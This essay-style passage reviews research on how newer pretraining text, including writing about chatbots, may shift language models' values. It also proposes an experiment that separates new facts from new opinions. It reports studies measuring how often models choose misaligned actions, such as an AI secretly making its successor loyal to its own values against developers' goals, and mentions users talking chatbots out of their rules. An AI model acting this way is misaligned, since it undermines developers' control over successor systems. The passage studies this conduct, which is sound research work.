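Newer text differs sharply from older text on the subject of chatbots. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nothing written before then describes people using it, whereas recent text contains a great deal about chatbots, including complaints, transcripts and warnings. A refreshed model is trained on this text and is then told, in effect, that it is a chatbot itself. This is an unusually direct form of the route of a new present, because the newer text changes the model's picture of its own role.

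Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects a model's behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text without documents that mention AI or sinister intelligent machines. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

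The test asked each model to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against the developers' intentions. The researchers wrote the invented documents around the questions drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks.

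| Material about AI in the training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows matter most for a refresh because they involve no invented text. Ordinary discussion of AI seems to have raised the rate by 14 to 18 points. But the filter was broad and removed over 9% of the pretraining documents, so the two models' training data differed in more than essays about rogue AI. The researchers could afford only one training run per condition, though they did vary the wording of the prompts and the order of the answers.

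Tice and colleagues also tried something similar to a refresh. After the main training, they added a billion tokens, half of them stories of well-behaved AI and half repeated older text. The stories made up less than a thousandth of the model's total training text. After the same post-training as the other models, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the model trained on such stories throughout. So a small amount of text can have a large effect if it comes last and keeps to one subject. A year of general web pages also comes last, but it covers many subjects.

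After post-training, the model that had read stories of bad behaviour throughout its training chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text, although it had chosen it more often as a base model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But adding such stories only late in training could produce a lasting increase in misaligned choices. A shift measured in a refreshed base model could therefore go in the opposite direction in the assistant.

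It's also unclear whether real discussion of AI pushes models toward better or worse behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) observes that most real examples of chatbots in pretraining text show them behaving well. But experts focus on how easily users can talk chatbots out of their rules, and writing about future superintelligence focuses on its dangers. The paper predicts that evidence about current systems will dominate if AI develops gradually. If so, newer text might improve a model's behaviour, as long as the systems people write about behave well.

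People who write about chatbots also write about their users. *Social Priors* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on documents describing people who use AI and found that such descriptions shape how models trust and cooperate. Training an assistant on newer text that describes many scammers and people trying to break chatbots could therefore make it more suspicious without teaching it any new opinion about suspicion.

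### Why comparing releases doesn't settle it

The easiest way to look for drift is to give the same questions to an old and a new version of a commercial model. In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) gave the Political Compass test 100 times each to two OpenAI models from March 2023. GPT-3.5 averaged −6.59 on the economic scale and −6.07 on the social scale, while GPT-4 averaged −5.40 and −4.73. Both models leaned left and libertarian, GPT-4 somewhat less so.

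This apparent small move to the centre may mostly reflect how strongly the two models answered, rather than which side they took. GPT-3.5 chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" 31% of the time, and GPT-4 only 3%. Milder answers bring a score closer to zero even if the model takes the same side on every statement, and training an assistant to sound measured would be enough to produce them. Weber and colleagues did not separate the strength of the answers from their direction.

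In the longest comparison, *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) collected 450,000 completions from 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, and grouped them by topic. The prompts were openings such as "Women can" and "Why are women so", with matching ones about men and about people in general. Fifteen topic groups about rape and sexual violence appeared across the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, and none appeared from GPT-4 onward. Completions about men were more positive than those about women in the early models, but less positive in GPT-4 and GPT-5.

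Their main argument is that discrimination changed its form instead of disappearing. Standard toxicity detectors rate the newer text as clean, but GPT-5 named breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 completions about men and in none about women. I find it hard to read this example as a view about gender. One completion of "Men can" lists possible questions, such as whether men can get breast cancer, which looks like an assistant guessing what someone meant by an unfinished sentence. GPT-2 did not do this. GPT-5 also refused 11.5% of the openings about women and 0.6% of those about men, so the remaining completions are not a fair sample of either.

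Whatever one makes of it, the trend can't be credited to newer text. Wyer and colleagues list what else changed between releases: the make-up and filtering of the pretraining data, training to follow instructions, filters on the company's servers, and sheer scale. They claim a pattern across generations, not the effect of any one cause. Their data contain a couple of hints about how much the other causes can do:

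- Between two GPT-3 models, the later of which added reinforcement learning from human feedback, the gap in attitudes toward men and women fell from 0.084 to 0.019 on one measure.
- Putting GPT-5's openings inside a system prompt changed the gap between men and women in talk of equity from 20.4 percentage points to −0.9, and a system prompt changes no weights at all.

Pretraining and post-training can also move a model in opposite directions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how closely generations of Qwen match human behaviour. The base models got closer with each generation, but the gap that post-training opened between base model and assistant also grew. Someone who looked only at the assistants would see the net effect and might conclude that little had changed.

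### New facts, new opinions, or both

An experiment that separates the effect of new facts from the effect of new opinions needs four versions of one base model, each given the same amount of continued pretraining on a different mixture of text. One mixture adds new facts, one adds new opinions, one adds both, and one adds neither. The version with neither is trained on text from before the cutoff, which shows how many answers change because of continued training alone.

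Suppose the topic is whether schools should ban phones and that, since the cutoff, trials of bans have reported results and newspaper columnists have come round to the idea. The four versions might approve of a ban at these invented rates:

| | Old opinions | New opinions |
|---|---|---|
| **Old facts** | 40% | 52% |
| **New facts** | 46% | 64% |

New facts add 6 points when the opinions are old and 12 when they are new, an average of 9. New opinions add 12 points when the facts are old and 18 when they are new, an average of 15. Together they add 24 points, 6 more than the sum of their separate effects, so in this example columnists are more persuasive when the trials support them.

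The researcher would then put the trial results in the prompt for all four versions. If the facts-only version's 6-point lead over the "neither" version disappears, the new text only taught the model facts relevant to values it already held. If the lead remains, the new text changed more than the model's factual knowledge.

To test whether a new sense of the present changes a model's values, the same four versions should also answer questions unrelated to the new facts. For example, election results and football scores don't bear on whether a wife should defer to her husband. If a version trained on them changed its answer to that question more than the "neither" version did, the new sense of the present would be a plausible cause, and the researcher could check whether the version's declared year and verb-tense year had moved too.

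*Value Drifts* (2025) offers a usable definition of a model's value on a topic, namely the probabilities that its answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on a position, averaged over many prompts. A single approval rate would miss a shift from opposing phone bans to staying neutral on them. The test should also include requests for advice, such as one from a head teacher drafting a phone policy.

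The researcher should then put all four versions through identical post-training and measure them before and after, because post-training reversed the order of the models in the experiments with stories about badly behaved AI.

The mixtures are hard to write because facts and opinions often appear together. A column that argues for phone bans usually cites the trials, and a news report about the trials often quotes people who approve of bans. A language model could rewrite the documents to remove either the facts or the opinions, but some would remain. *Social Priors* forbade its document writers to describe the assistant's nature and screened the results, but still found a document stating that the system was "optimized for a world" of users who manipulate and evade. The formula that Ceron and colleagues used for data stance could check for leftover opinions. If the facts-only mixture leans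 further toward bans than the "neither" mixture, opinions have leaked in. The rewriting model could also add its own views, the same problem the makers of period models had with modern judges.

Compute is a smaller obstacle. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 GPU-hours for each model they trained from scratch, but Öncel and colleagues did their continued pretraining on a single machine with eight GPUs and found that performance levelled off within the first third of a run. This makes it practical to train each version several times. Repeats are necessary because chance differences between runs, like the quirks of single dates, could hide an effect as small as the 6 points in the example.

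The other difficulty is that opinion on most subjects hardly changes in a year. A period model would give the experiment larger changes to detect. Training the 1913 version of Ranke-4B further on text from the next three decades would cover two world wars and, in many countries, women gaining the vote.
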